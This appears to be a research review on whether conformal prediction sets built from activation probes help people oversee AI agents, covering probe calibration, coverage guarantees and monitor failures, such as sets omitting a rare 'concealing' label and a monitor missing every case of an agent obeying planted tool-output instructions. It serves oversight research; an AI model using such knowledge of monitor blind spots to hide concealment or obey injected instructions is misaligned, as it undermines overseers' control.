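# Do prediction sets over a model's internal concepts help people oversee AI agents?

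## What an overseer is shown and what counts as help

AI agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, running programs or editing files. Organisations that use them often put a person, the overseer, in charge of deciding whether to accept what an agent does, stop it or investigate. Overseers can read what the agent writes and watch what it does. Developers also have tools that analyse the numbers the agent's neural network computes as it runs. Most of these tools give a single answer or a score. A tool could instead return a prediction set, a list of possible states built to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Nobody appears to have tested such sets on people overseeing an agent, so evidence on whether they help has to come from related work: studies of people labelling photographs with prediction sets, studies of people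 judging AI systems with other displays, and tests of the tools without people.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, give an example of what an overseer would face. They trained Llama-2, a language model, to do household tasks in AlfWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores by typing commands. The task was to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. The agent sensibly went towards the toilet and searched the shelves, but midway through it began to act as though a drawer held the roll. The drawer did not exist, so the command was invalid and the task failed.

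Suppose a person is overseeing the agent when the drawer first comes up. Looking in a drawer is reasonable, so the overseer can learn little from the action alone. They can let the agent continue, stop it, or investigate, which here means pausing it and checking whether the room has a drawer at all. The stakes are low with a paper roll, but an overseer has the same three options when an agent is halfway through changing a company's files.

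### From activations to a readout

At every step, the language model turns the text so far into activations, the numbers its layers compute to predict the next word. Activations carry much information about what the model is doing, but as raw lists of numbers they are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

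The usual way around this is to use a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe as a small model trained on the hidden states, or activations, of the larger model being monitored. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm or takes some other action. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples. Because the large model computes its activations anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe.

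Kaur and colleagues trained probes of this kind to tell succeeding steps from failing ones. In AlfWorld, the probes were right between 60% and 95% of the time, depending on the step and the layer the activations came from. An internal concept is a property, such as "this step is failing", that a probe or similar tool detects in activations. The readout is whatever the tool reports to the overseer.

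Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses to catch misuse of its Gemini models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists other targets of recent probe research, including hallucination, misalignment and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). Probes attract interest partly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that as models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems this way.

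Humans tend to become involved late in these systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic in layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The person may therefore see only the few cases that earlier layers passed on, so what the display shows them matters a great deal.

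A readout can take different forms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The Jacobian lens gives the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it partly by filtering out spurious items. A readout can also come from a source other than activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each of its own conversations and produce a flag for possible harm, the type of harm, a priority score for human review, a note on whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. A prediction set would differ from all of these in having a stated rate at which it contains the truth.

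### Building a prediction set

That rate comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to decide which labels enter the set. It works "without any assumptions at all on the model" (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The most common version is split conformal prediction, and the steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

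Suppose a probe gives each step of an agent's work four probabilities that add up to 1, for the labels "following instructions", "unsure", "concealing" and "other". The designer wants prediction sets that miss the true label at most 10% of the time.

1. Collect a calibration set: steps that played no part in training the probe and whose true labels are known. Here there are 19.
2. Give each calibration step a score, equal to one minus the probability that the probe gave to the true label. A step that was truly "unsure", and to which the probe gave "unsure" 0.70, scores 0.30. High scores mean the probe did badly.
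3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. With n calibration steps and an error rate α, it is the score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. That is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new step, score every label in the same way, as one minus its probability, and keep the labels that score 0.80 or less. In other words, keep every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

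At the step with the drawer, the result might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Unsure | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| Concealing | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The overseer sees {following instructions, unsure}.

Taking the 18th score out of 19 as the threshold relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the 19 old steps and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Ties aside, the new step's score for its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls at or below the threshold when it takes one of the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90%. The same guarantee holds for a poor probe, but its sets are larger. If the probe's scores are pure noise, Angelopoulos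 and Bates note, each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the required rate.

The procedure guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time across all cases taken together. That figure is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and 19 cases is a small set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for a single calibration set, which here is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve would give coverage below 80%. They suggest roughly 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. A small calibration set also limits how much coverage the designer can guarantee. With 19 cases, guaranteeing 95% would require using the largest score as the threshold, and guaranteeing more than 95% would require including every label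 in every set.

The set in the example leaves out "concealing", quite possibly the label the overseer cares about most. The method still worked as designed, because the probe gave "concealing" a 15% chance, below the 20% cut-off, and that cut-off depends only on how often the sets are right overall. If agents concealed something in 5 steps out of 100, a tool could leave "concealing" out of every set and still reach 95% coverage by including the true label for all the other steps. Class-conditional coverage, which is measured separately for the steps that truly belong to each label, would reveal this.

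### What counts as help

A readout can lead the overseer to better decisions, so that they stop more bad steps and interrupt fewer good ones. It can also lead to worse ones, as when an overseer who had doubts about the drawer sees {following instructions, unsure} and lets the agent carry on. It can also affect trust. An overseer's trust matches the tool when their reliance on it rises and falls with how often it is right. Someone who accepts every readout from a tool that is right 95% of the time will do well in a test, but will go on accepting every readout after the agent moves to new work and the tool gets worse. Good decisions in the test would not reveal this problem, so a study has to measure trust separately from the quality of decisions.

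Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is a weak measure by itself. If 5% of steps hide a real problem, an overseer who always presses "continue" is 95% accurate but catches none of the problems. Two other rates measure the two kinds of error separately. The rate of missed problems is the share of real problems that the overseer lets through, and the rate of false alarms is the share of harmless steps that the overseer stops or investigates.

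In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) object more deeply to accuracy because it depends on how things happened to turn out and treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose that, at the step with the drawer, letting a concealing agent continue carries a loss of 100, investigating carries a loss of 5, and continuing in any other state carries none. If the 15% for "concealing" is right, the average loss is 15 for continuing and 5 for investigating, so the overseer should investigate. Yet in 85 such cases out of 100 there will be no concealment to find, and investigating would count as a mistake in a simple measure of accuracy. An overseer who takes the set as the full list of possible states would expect no loss from continuing, because the set leaves out "concealing". A fair study therefore has to fix the loss for each error in advance and tell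 the participants what it is.

An overseer also needs to know whether a rate applies to each step or to the whole task. Gao (2026) calculates the difference for alarms in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If false alarms are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step will raise at least one in 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of harmless twenty-step tasks. Prediction sets have the same problem. With 90% coverage at each step and independent misses, all ten sets in a ten-step task would contain the true label only 35% of the time, but an overseer told "90%" could easily think it describes the whole task.

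Gao also shows why figures on a tool's performance can't replace figures on decisions. One of the study's monitors looked for signs that an agent was about to obey instructions planted in the output of a tool it had used. The monitor ranked attempts well. Given one bad attempt and one harmless one, it scored the bad one higher about 92% of the time. Yet at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed on at least one try. The test was small, with two fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set beforehand, but that would not easily explain missing all 38.

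Reliance is harder to define for sets than for single answers. When a tool gives one answer, over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. With a set, over-reliance means choosing one of its labels when the true label is missing, and under-reliance means choosing a label outside the set when the true label is in it. Choosing the wrong label from a set that contains the true one is a third kind of error. Because a set lists states rather than recommending an action, researchers studying oversight also have to decide beforehand which of the three actions counts as following the set.

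Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, use a simpler measure, the adoption rate, which is how often people choose their answer from the set. It can be compared directly with coverage, which is how often the set contains the correct answer. If both are 94%, people's overall reliance on the sets is about right, but they may still be departing from the sets in the wrong 6% of cases.

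The last measure is time. Cresswell and colleagues recorded how long each participant took to complete a whole test. For an overseer, one would also count the time spent on investigations and anything the agent does in the meantime if nobody pauses it.

### What a fair test compares

Whether prediction sets help an overseer can depend on what they are compared with. The drawer step shows how much the displays differ, even when they all come from the same four probabilities.

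| Condition | What the overseer sees | What the comparison with a set tests |
|---|---|---|
| No readout | the agent's messages and actions | whether the set adds anything to ordinary supervision |
| Single answer | following instructions | whether seeing alternatives helps |
| Score | concealing: 0.15 | whether one graded number would do |
| Top-k list, k = 3 | following instructions, unsure, concealing | whether it matters that the list changes length |
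| Tool alone | nothing; a fixed rule acts on the readout | whether the person adds anything |

A top-k list shows the k highest-ranked labels, with k the same for every case. Here it is the only list that contains "concealing", but that is a small success because it shows three of the four labels every time. An overseer who finds "concealing" on nearly every list will soon stop noticing it. A list of three would be more informative if there were twenty labels to choose from.

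Cresswell and colleagues provide a good model for a fair comparison. They gave people no help, a top-3 list or a conformal set on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and sorting proper names into types. Each combination of task and help had 50 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. The researchers measured how often the top-3 list missed the true label on the calibration data and built the conformal sets with the same error rate, so that neither kind of list would have an advantage simply from containing the true label more often. They also left out the order of the labels and their probabilities, so that people saw only which labels were on the list.

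The experiment had no condition in which people saw a score. This gap matters for oversight because probes usually produce a score that is compared with a threshold. The experiment did compare people with the model alone, and on two of the three tasks the model's top answer did better than the people it was helping. Without that comparison, a study can report that a display improved people's decisions even when using the model's answer alone would have worked better.

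Studies also need to choose carefully what the group without a readout sees. Gao points out that a model's activations are computed from the text it has been given, so a perfect reader of that text could in principle work out everything they contain. A readout could still help real overseers, who read imperfectly and may not see all of the text. But if a study hides the agent's messages from the group without the readout, the readout will appear to add information that was already in the messages.

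### The premises behind the claim

Prediction sets over a model's internal concepts help overseers only if the concepts are valid, the coverage guarantee holds in use, people can act well on a set, and the set works better than simpler displays.

The validity of the calibration labels comes first because the guarantee applies to them whether or not they are correct. If annotators marked some steps "following instructions" when the agent was hiding something, the sets will contain the wrong label nine times in ten. Kaur and colleagues had a workable definition of failure. They ran several continuations from each step and averaged the rewards, so a failing step is one whose continuations tend to earn low rewards. It is much harder to define "concealing" in a comparable way.

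In practice, the guarantee depends on new steps resembling the calibration steps. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. There can also be less data than there appears to be, because several steps from one task are not independent cases. Gao calculates that it takes 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. One of the study's four settings had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold there.

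Mathematics alone can't settle whether people can act well on a set, because that depends on how they use it. Hullman and colleagues observe that a set doesn't show which of its members is likelier, and that there is no single correct way to use one to get the best average result. In earlier studies, some people reported choosing an answer themselves and then checking whether it was in the set, while others reported considering only the labels in the set. A cautious person might choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed labels is least bad. At the step with the drawer, the cautious person and the person who considers only the listed labels would both overlook "concealing", because it isn't listed. Only someone who already suspected concealment, and trusted that suspicion over the set, would investigate for that reason.

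The claim looks weakest when prediction sets are compared with simpler displays. Anyone who can see all four probabilities and the threshold can work out the set, so apart from the single number that calibration adds, the set contains less information than the scores it came from. If it helps more than they do, it must be because people find a short list easier to use well than a row of decimals. That is plausible, and experiments with photographs can test it, since nobody disputes what a photograph of a bottle shows. Those experiments can't settle whether the label "concealing" corresponds to anything real inside an agent, because that depends on how the tools turn activations into labels.

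## How prediction sets are built from a model's activations

A conformal guarantee covers only the output of the conformal step, not later steps. When a tool combines conformal prediction with activations, what the guarantee covers therefore depends on where the tool applies that step. Some researchers use it to label data before they train a probe. Others use it to decide when a trained probe should give an answer, or to turn the probe's probabilities into a set, as in the example with the drawer. The papers describe these uses in similar language, so an overseer can't tell from the description "conformal, 90%" what is right 90% of the time.

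### Labelling steps by how they tend to turn out

Kaur and colleagues studied agents that act over many steps, so their work comes closest to what an overseer needs. Besides AlfWorld, they used ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which the agent does school science experiments, such as testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity. Both simulators give a reward when a task ends, but AlfWorld's reflects only whether the agent reached the goal, while ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals.

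A step's own reward is the average outcome of several continuations from that point. For example, if the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 continuations, the step's reward would be 0.3. This reward depends on the agent as much as on the step, since a stronger agent might succeed more often from the same position.

Next they had to decide which rewards count as success. They took calibration steps of both kinds, successful and failing, and calculated two p-values for every new step. The p-value for success is

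p_s = (successful calibration steps with the same or a lower reward + 1) / (all successful calibration steps + 1).

The p-value for failure, p_f, is computed the same way, but by counting failing calibration steps with the same or a higher reward. A small p_s means that few successful steps have rewards as low as this step's, while a small p_f means that few failing steps have rewards as high. With a cut-off of 0.1 for both, the rule labels a step a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and a failure if p_f is at least 0.1 and p_s is below 0.1.

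This amounts to building a prediction set for each step and labeling the step only if the set contains exactly one outcome. The set includes "success" if p_s is at least 0.1 and "failure" if p_f is at least 0.1. The table shows an example of each case, using invented rewards for 19 successful and 19 failing calibration steps. In the rows marked "overlapping", the lowest reward among the successful steps is 0.4 and the highest among the failing ones is 0.6. In the row marked "separate", those figures are 0.7 and 0.3.

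| Calibration rewards | Reward of new step | p_s | p_f | Set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.9 | (15 + 1)/20 = 0.80 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | {success} | success |
| Overlapping | 0.1 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | (13 + 1)/20 = 0.70 | {failure} | failure |
| Overlapping | 0.5 | (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15 | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 | {success, failure} | none |
| Separate | 0.5 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | empty | none |

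The last two rows require different calibration data, because a reward can look normal for both kinds of step only if their rewards overlap, and abnormal for both only if there is a gap between them. A tool with one fixed calibration set will therefore produce sets of two or empty sets, but never both. In this example, the same reward of 0.5 gives a set of two or an empty set depending only on the calibration data, though an overseer might take the empty set as a sign of a stranger event.

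### What the 10% covers

Kaur and colleagues prove that the rule labels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes, provided new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps. Under that assumption, a successful step has a p_s below 0.1 at most 10% of the time. The rule labels such a step a failure only if its p_f is also at least 0.1, so at most 10% of successful steps are mislabeled. The same reasoning applies to failing steps.

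Each p-value uses calibration steps of only one kind, either successes or failures, so the limit holds separately for each kind. Like class-conditional coverage, this is more useful to an overseer than a marginal guarantee.

The 10% is a share of all failing steps, though, not of the labels. If the rewards were pure noise, with the same distribution for successful and failing steps, the rule would label the highest tenth as successes and the lowest tenth as failures, leave the other 80% unlabelled, and get half of its labels wrong. The guarantee would still hold, because only 10% of failing steps would be labelled successes. Ruling this out requires knowing how many steps went unlabelled, which Kaur and colleagues don't report.

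They also start from calibration steps already labeled as successful or failing, and they don't explain how they assigned the labels. If they went by the outcome of the whole run, a sensible early step in a run that later failed would count as failing, and the guarantee for new steps would rest on that same definition of failure.

The most important limit is that the conformal guarantee covers the labels but not the output of the probes. After the steps were labeled, the researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and each point in the task. Each probe takes the activations at the last word of the record so far and returns one number that scores success against failure. Suppose the labels are wrong for 10% of a group of failing steps, and a probe disagrees with the labels for 25% of them. The probe is then wrong about between 15% and 35% of the steps, depending on how many of its disagreements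 fall on wrong labels.

A designer could partly fix this by setting aside more labelled steps and calibrating the probe's own output on them. The resulting sets would contain the label at the chosen rate, but their accuracy would be limited by the accuracy of the labels.

The gap is wider in live use. The rewards come from letting the agent finish the same task repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator that can return to an earlier state but unacceptable when the agent is changing a company's files. The overseer of a working agent would therefore have to rely on the probe without the rewards, and only the rewards come with a guarantee.

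### How well the probes matched the labels

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 889 of ScienceWorld's 1,443 training runs and split the rest equally between calibrating the labels and training the probes. For AlfWorld, they fine-tuned on 1,710 of 2,851 runs and split the rest the same way. They then compared the probes with the labels on new tasks.

On familiar types of ScienceWorld tasks, the probes were 83% to 100% accurate across the four reported layers, and two thirds of the results were 100%. On unfamiliar tasks, with new combinations of objects or new layouts, most results were between 73% and 100%, but the layer 8 probe was only 50% accurate at the tenth step. The AlfWorld probes did worse, with accuracies of 60% to 95%. The researchers suggest that ScienceWorld's partial credit makes step rewards more precise, which gives the probes better labels to learn from.

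These percentages probably rest on very few steps. Every AlfWorld result is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each came from 20 test steps. At the tenth step of the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, one layer got 50% and the other three got 100%, as if there were only two steps to classify. The tables also list an F1 score of 0.67 for a probe with 100% accuracy, although a perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. The F1 scores listed for familiar tasks closely follow the accuracies listed for unfamiliar ones, so the columns of results may be mixed up. These problems don't undermine the finding that activations carry a signal about failure, but an overseer shouldn't expect a probe to be right 100% of the time.

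The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases, the ambiguous steps that have no label, because a probe's accuracy can't be measured on them. In use, the probe would still give those steps a confident-looking number.

A probe can detect something that accompanies failure without affecting it. To check for this, Kaur and colleagues found the direction that separates successful from failing runs and added a small amount of it to the agent's activations at the third step of ScienceWorld tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, which would be about four more successes on the 360 familiar test tasks. They call this competitive with methods that need more compute, but on the same tests, generating several attempts and picking the best added 2.8%, and a common form of preference training added 6.8%. They describe the steering results as preliminary, and such a small gain is weak evidence that the direction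 causes success.

### Answering only when confident

Kaur and colleagues' probes make a prediction at every step, even when their confidence is low. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, apply a confidence threshold to the probe's output, so it makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. In most of their tests, the probe uses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. It predicts whether the response will, for example, refuse a question or break a required format. The labels are easy to obtain because a program can extract them from the finished response.

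Ashok and May set the threshold using a validation set of prompts with known outcomes. They pick the lowest confidence for which the probe is right in at least 90% of the cases that reach it. If 100 validation cases reach a confidence of 0.7 and the probe is right in 85 of them, 0.7 is too low. If 60 cases reach 0.8 and the probe is right in 54, 0.8 can serve as the threshold. If no threshold meets the 90% requirement, the probe never answers.

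The paper introduces this rule with the standard conformal guarantee, but the rule aims for 90% accuracy among the answers given. Standard 90% coverage counts an empty set as a miss, so a probe that gives either one label or none could give no label in at most 10% of cases. On the study's multiple-choice questions, the probes gave a label only 37% of the time on average. The rule also makes no allowance for luck in the validation data. If a probe gets 54 of 60 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 80% and 96%, and choosing a threshold because it passed makes it more likely that accuracy on new data will fall short of 90%.

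The results fit this reading. The probes usually stayed above 90% when they answered, but on one format task, which required JSON (a structured way of writing data), accuracy went as low as 84%. How often they answered varied enormously:

| What the probe predicts | How often it gives an answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses or complies, on a mix of malicious and harmless prompts | 83% |
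| Whether the model declines to answer, on two sets that include unanswerable questions | 44% and 15% |
| Whether the response breaks the JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, never on a third |
| Whether the response will be a low-confidence one | about 4% |

The last two rows are discouraging for a person overseeing an agent. A warning that appears in 4% of cases may deserve attention, but the other 96% haven't been shown to be safe, and an overseer could easily assume they are. The system can still be useful without a person involved. In the conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, an early-warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by 91%.

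Ashok and May's probes could predict what the model would do but not whether it would be correct, which matters a great deal for oversight. Probes trained to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly had accuracy close to chance. Kaur and colleagues' better results on failure don't necessarily contradict this, because their probes read activations after the agent had acted and seen the simulator's replies, when the text already contained evidence of how the task was going.

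Whether a probe gives early warning also needs checking in each case. Ashok and May's probes run before the model responds, so any warning comes in time. But an agent's failure develops over many steps, and a probe may detect it only after it has happened. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) measured this in language models that get stuck in a loop while responding. Probes on Mistral detected 99% of the failures, but the typical first alarm came after the loop had begun. Probes on Apertus and Llama, however, warned before most loops. A probe with a high detection rate can therefore help people investigate failures but still warn too late to help stop them.

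### Sets of truth values

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) comes closer to the kind of set in the drawer example. It uses the labels "true", "false" and "neither", and applies the conformal step directly to the probe's output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on simple statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For "neither", they invented names that the models could not have learned about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

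The method trains three probes, one for each label, on the activations at every token of a statement, because the signal may not sit at the end. It then combines their outputs into three probabilities. Each label gets the conformal score

(1 − (its probability − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2.

Probabilities of 0.60 for "true", 0.30 for "false" and 0.10 for "neither" give scores of 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75. The prediction set includes every label whose score is below a threshold, which is calibrated so that sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all cases but may not hold for a particular kind of case.

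Whether an uncertain statement gets two labels or an empty set depends on the calibration, as with the step rewards. Only the probe's top choice can score below 0.5. If the top choice is right for well over 90% of the calibration statements, the threshold ends up below 0.5, so no set can hold two labels and every uncertain statement gets an empty set. If it is right for well under 90%, the threshold is above 0.5, so the top choice always gets in and no set is ever empty. This gives reason to doubt Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's interpretation, which takes several labels as a sign of uncertainty and an empty set as a sign that the statement is too unusual to classify.

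A user would not see the difference anyway, because the probe abstains whenever the set is empty or has more than one label. Kaur and colleagues' method also abstains on ambiguous steps, and Ashok and May's probes give one label or none. All three methods use the set as an internal filter, so the user sees at most one label. Showing an overseer a set such as {following instructions, unsure} would require keeping the sets that these methods discard.

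The paper's most instructive experiment tests what happens when a label is missing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took older probes that separate only true from false, calibrated them on true and false statements, and then also tested them on the statements about invented cities. Ideally, these would have produced empty sets or sets containing both labels, since neither label was right. Instead, in the example they examine most closely, a probe on Llama-3-8B confidently labelled most of them "true" or "false". Users therefore can't rely on conformal prediction to reveal that its designer left out a label. If an agent were in a state that no label covered, the prediction set could likewise be small, confident and wrong.

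The three-label probes did better. Their Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.96 on city statements, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on word definitions. They did worse when the subject changed, and probes trained on cities averaged 0.63 on the other two subjects, or 0.82 counting only the statements on which they didn't abstain. Some of that improvement must come from dropping the harder statements, so it has to be weighed against how many statements the probes leave for a person to deal with.

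Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also give stronger evidence than Kaur and colleagues that their probes found something the model uses. They shifted the activations along the "true" direction and checked whether the probability of the correct word changed differently from that of a random word. The difference was statistically significant in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and subject, compared with 24 for a simpler probe based on the difference between average true and false activations.

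Their labels still come from maps and reference works. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training would have no information either way, so the right label for its internal state would be "neither". The guarantee applies to the label a person gave the statement, which may not match the model's internal state.

### Sets of answers

Activations can also improve a prediction set whose labels come from elsewhere. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of possible answers to a question. It samples 10 to 50 answers from the model, groups those that match, and uses the activations to help decide which answers belong in the set.

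To score an answer, the method calculates how probable its words are at each layer of the model, once with the question in the text and once without it. If the average negative log-probability falls from 5.0 without the question to 2.0 with it, that layer contributes 3.0. The method adds up the contributions of all layers and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1 among the answers to that question, which gives each answer an internal rating. An answer's final rating is the average of its internal rating and the fraction of attempts that produced it. An answer that appears in 12 of 20 attempts and has an internal rating of 0.9 gets (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses the final ratings to build the prediction sets.

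The method guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate. There is a limit to how low the error rate can go, because a set can't contain an answer that the model never produced. If none of the model's attempts is acceptable for 8% of the calibration questions, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 8%. An oversight tool that collected candidate explanations by sampling would have the same kind of limit.

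The gains over SConU-Pro, a method based on the model's outputs, were clearest when the researchers calibrated on exam questions in one subject and tested on another. The average share of sets with no acceptable answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. When calibration and test questions came from the same medical dataset, the average set shrank only slightly, from 1.70 answers to 1.63 for one model and from 1.64 to 1.58 for another. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the sets were smaller and the error rate was about the same.

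Wang and colleagues claim only that their scores hold up better in practice when the subject changes, not that the guarantee still applies. This supports looking inside the model, since the activations seem to carry information about reliability that the outputs lose. But the method doesn't show what the model is doing internally to an overseer, who would see two possible answers but not the activations used to score them.

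### Sets of steps in a failed run

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction sets that an overseer could easily understand. Given a failed agent run, the method returns a stretch of consecutive steps designed to contain the decisive error, defined as the earliest error from which the system can't recover. The scores come from language models that read the written record and rate how likely each step is to contain the error, not from activations.

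One version of the method starts at the first step and keeps a running total of the ratings, each divided by the number of steps in the run. Suppose the ratings in a five-step run are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The running totals are then 0.02, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. If the threshold is 0.19, the set is steps 1 to 3, whose totals are below it. To choose the threshold, the researchers use calibration runs in which the decisive step is known. They take the running total at that step in each run and apply the usual conformal rule. Other versions work backwards from the end, or combine both directions to isolate an error in the middle.

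If calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable, the set contains the decisive error at the chosen rate, which was 80% in the main tests. Unlike the guarantee for Kaur and colleagues' probes, this one applies directly to the sets the user sees. It also assumes that each failed run has a single decisive error.

The sets were rather long on real failures. Feng and colleagues used 184 annotated examples from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The best method removed 31% of the steps on average, so a person looking for the error would still have to read more than two thirds of the run, with a 20% chance that the error was in the part they skipped.

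On artificial failures the sets were often shorter, but not always because the ratings were good. In one setting where most errors came early, the method that starts from the first step removed 65% of the run with a fine-tuned judge, a language model trained for the task. It removed 64% with an untrained judge, even though that judge had located errors no better than random guessing in a separate test on mathematical problems. If every step gets the same rating, the running total depends only on how far into the run a step is, so the method would select about the first third of every run in this setting. Such sets have valid coverage and a convenient length, but contain no information about the particular run. Testing only coverage and set size would not reveal this, so a study of overseers would need a comparison group that knows only where errors usually occur.

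Feng and colleagues also used the sets automatically, by returning the system to the first step in the set and letting it try again. They compared this with restarting from the single most suspicious step. On three groups of mathematical problems, 77%, 68% and 75% of runs succeeded with the sets, against 76%, 67% and 71% with the single step. These differences were all within the margin of error. Feng and colleagues suggest that people could use the sets for debugging, but they didn't test that.

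The method works with any score for a step, so a probe could replace the judge. Kaur and colleagues' probes already produce a number for each step of an agent's work. Using those numbers as the scores would give an overseer a prediction set that is based on activations and has its own guarantee, though it would only help with investigating a run after it had failed.

None of these studies had a person make decisions with the output:

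| Method | What it reads | Labels | What the guarantee covers | Test setting | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | activations after each step | success or failure of a step | labels on step rewards, with at most 10% errors for each kind of step; not the probe | Llama-2-7B agents in two simulated worlds | none |
| Ashok and May | activations at the end of the prompt | what the response will do | aims for 90% accuracy when the probe answers, with no allowance for sampling error | mainly Llama-3.1-8B, on questions, classification and refusals | none |
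| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | activations throughout a statement | true, false or neither | the set contains the human-assigned label 90% of the time overall | 16 models, single factual statements | none |
| Wang and colleagues | activations at all layers, plus answer frequency | possible answers | the set contains an acceptable answer at the chosen rate, above a floor set by sampling | five models, question answering | none |
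| Feng and colleagues | the written record only | steps of a failed run | the set contains the decisive error at the chosen rate | real and artificial failures of multi-agent systems | none; suggested for debugging |

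## What a prediction set tells the person reading it

Coverage describes how well a tool performs over many cases, but an overseer has to decide about a single case. This difference matters most when the state the overseer worries about is rare.

### Rare harm

Suppose an organisation runs an agent 1,000 times and 10 of the runs are harmful. A tool that returns {benign} every time misses all 10 harmful runs but is right about the other 990, so its marginal coverage is 99%, above a 90% target.

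Overall coverage can hide this because it is an average of the coverage in each class, weighted by the number of runs. Here, 99 of every 100 runs are benign and have 100% coverage, so overall coverage is 99% even though coverage for the harmful runs is zero.

Real classifiers can come close to always returning {benign}. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) built 90% prediction sets for four public collections of molecules, each with a yes/no label such as whether a compound is toxic. They calibrated the sets in two ways, with a single threshold and with a separate threshold for each label, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

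| What the label records | Share of the rarer class | Its coverage, single threshold | Its coverage, separate thresholds | Average set size, single → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggering a cell's stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Failing clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

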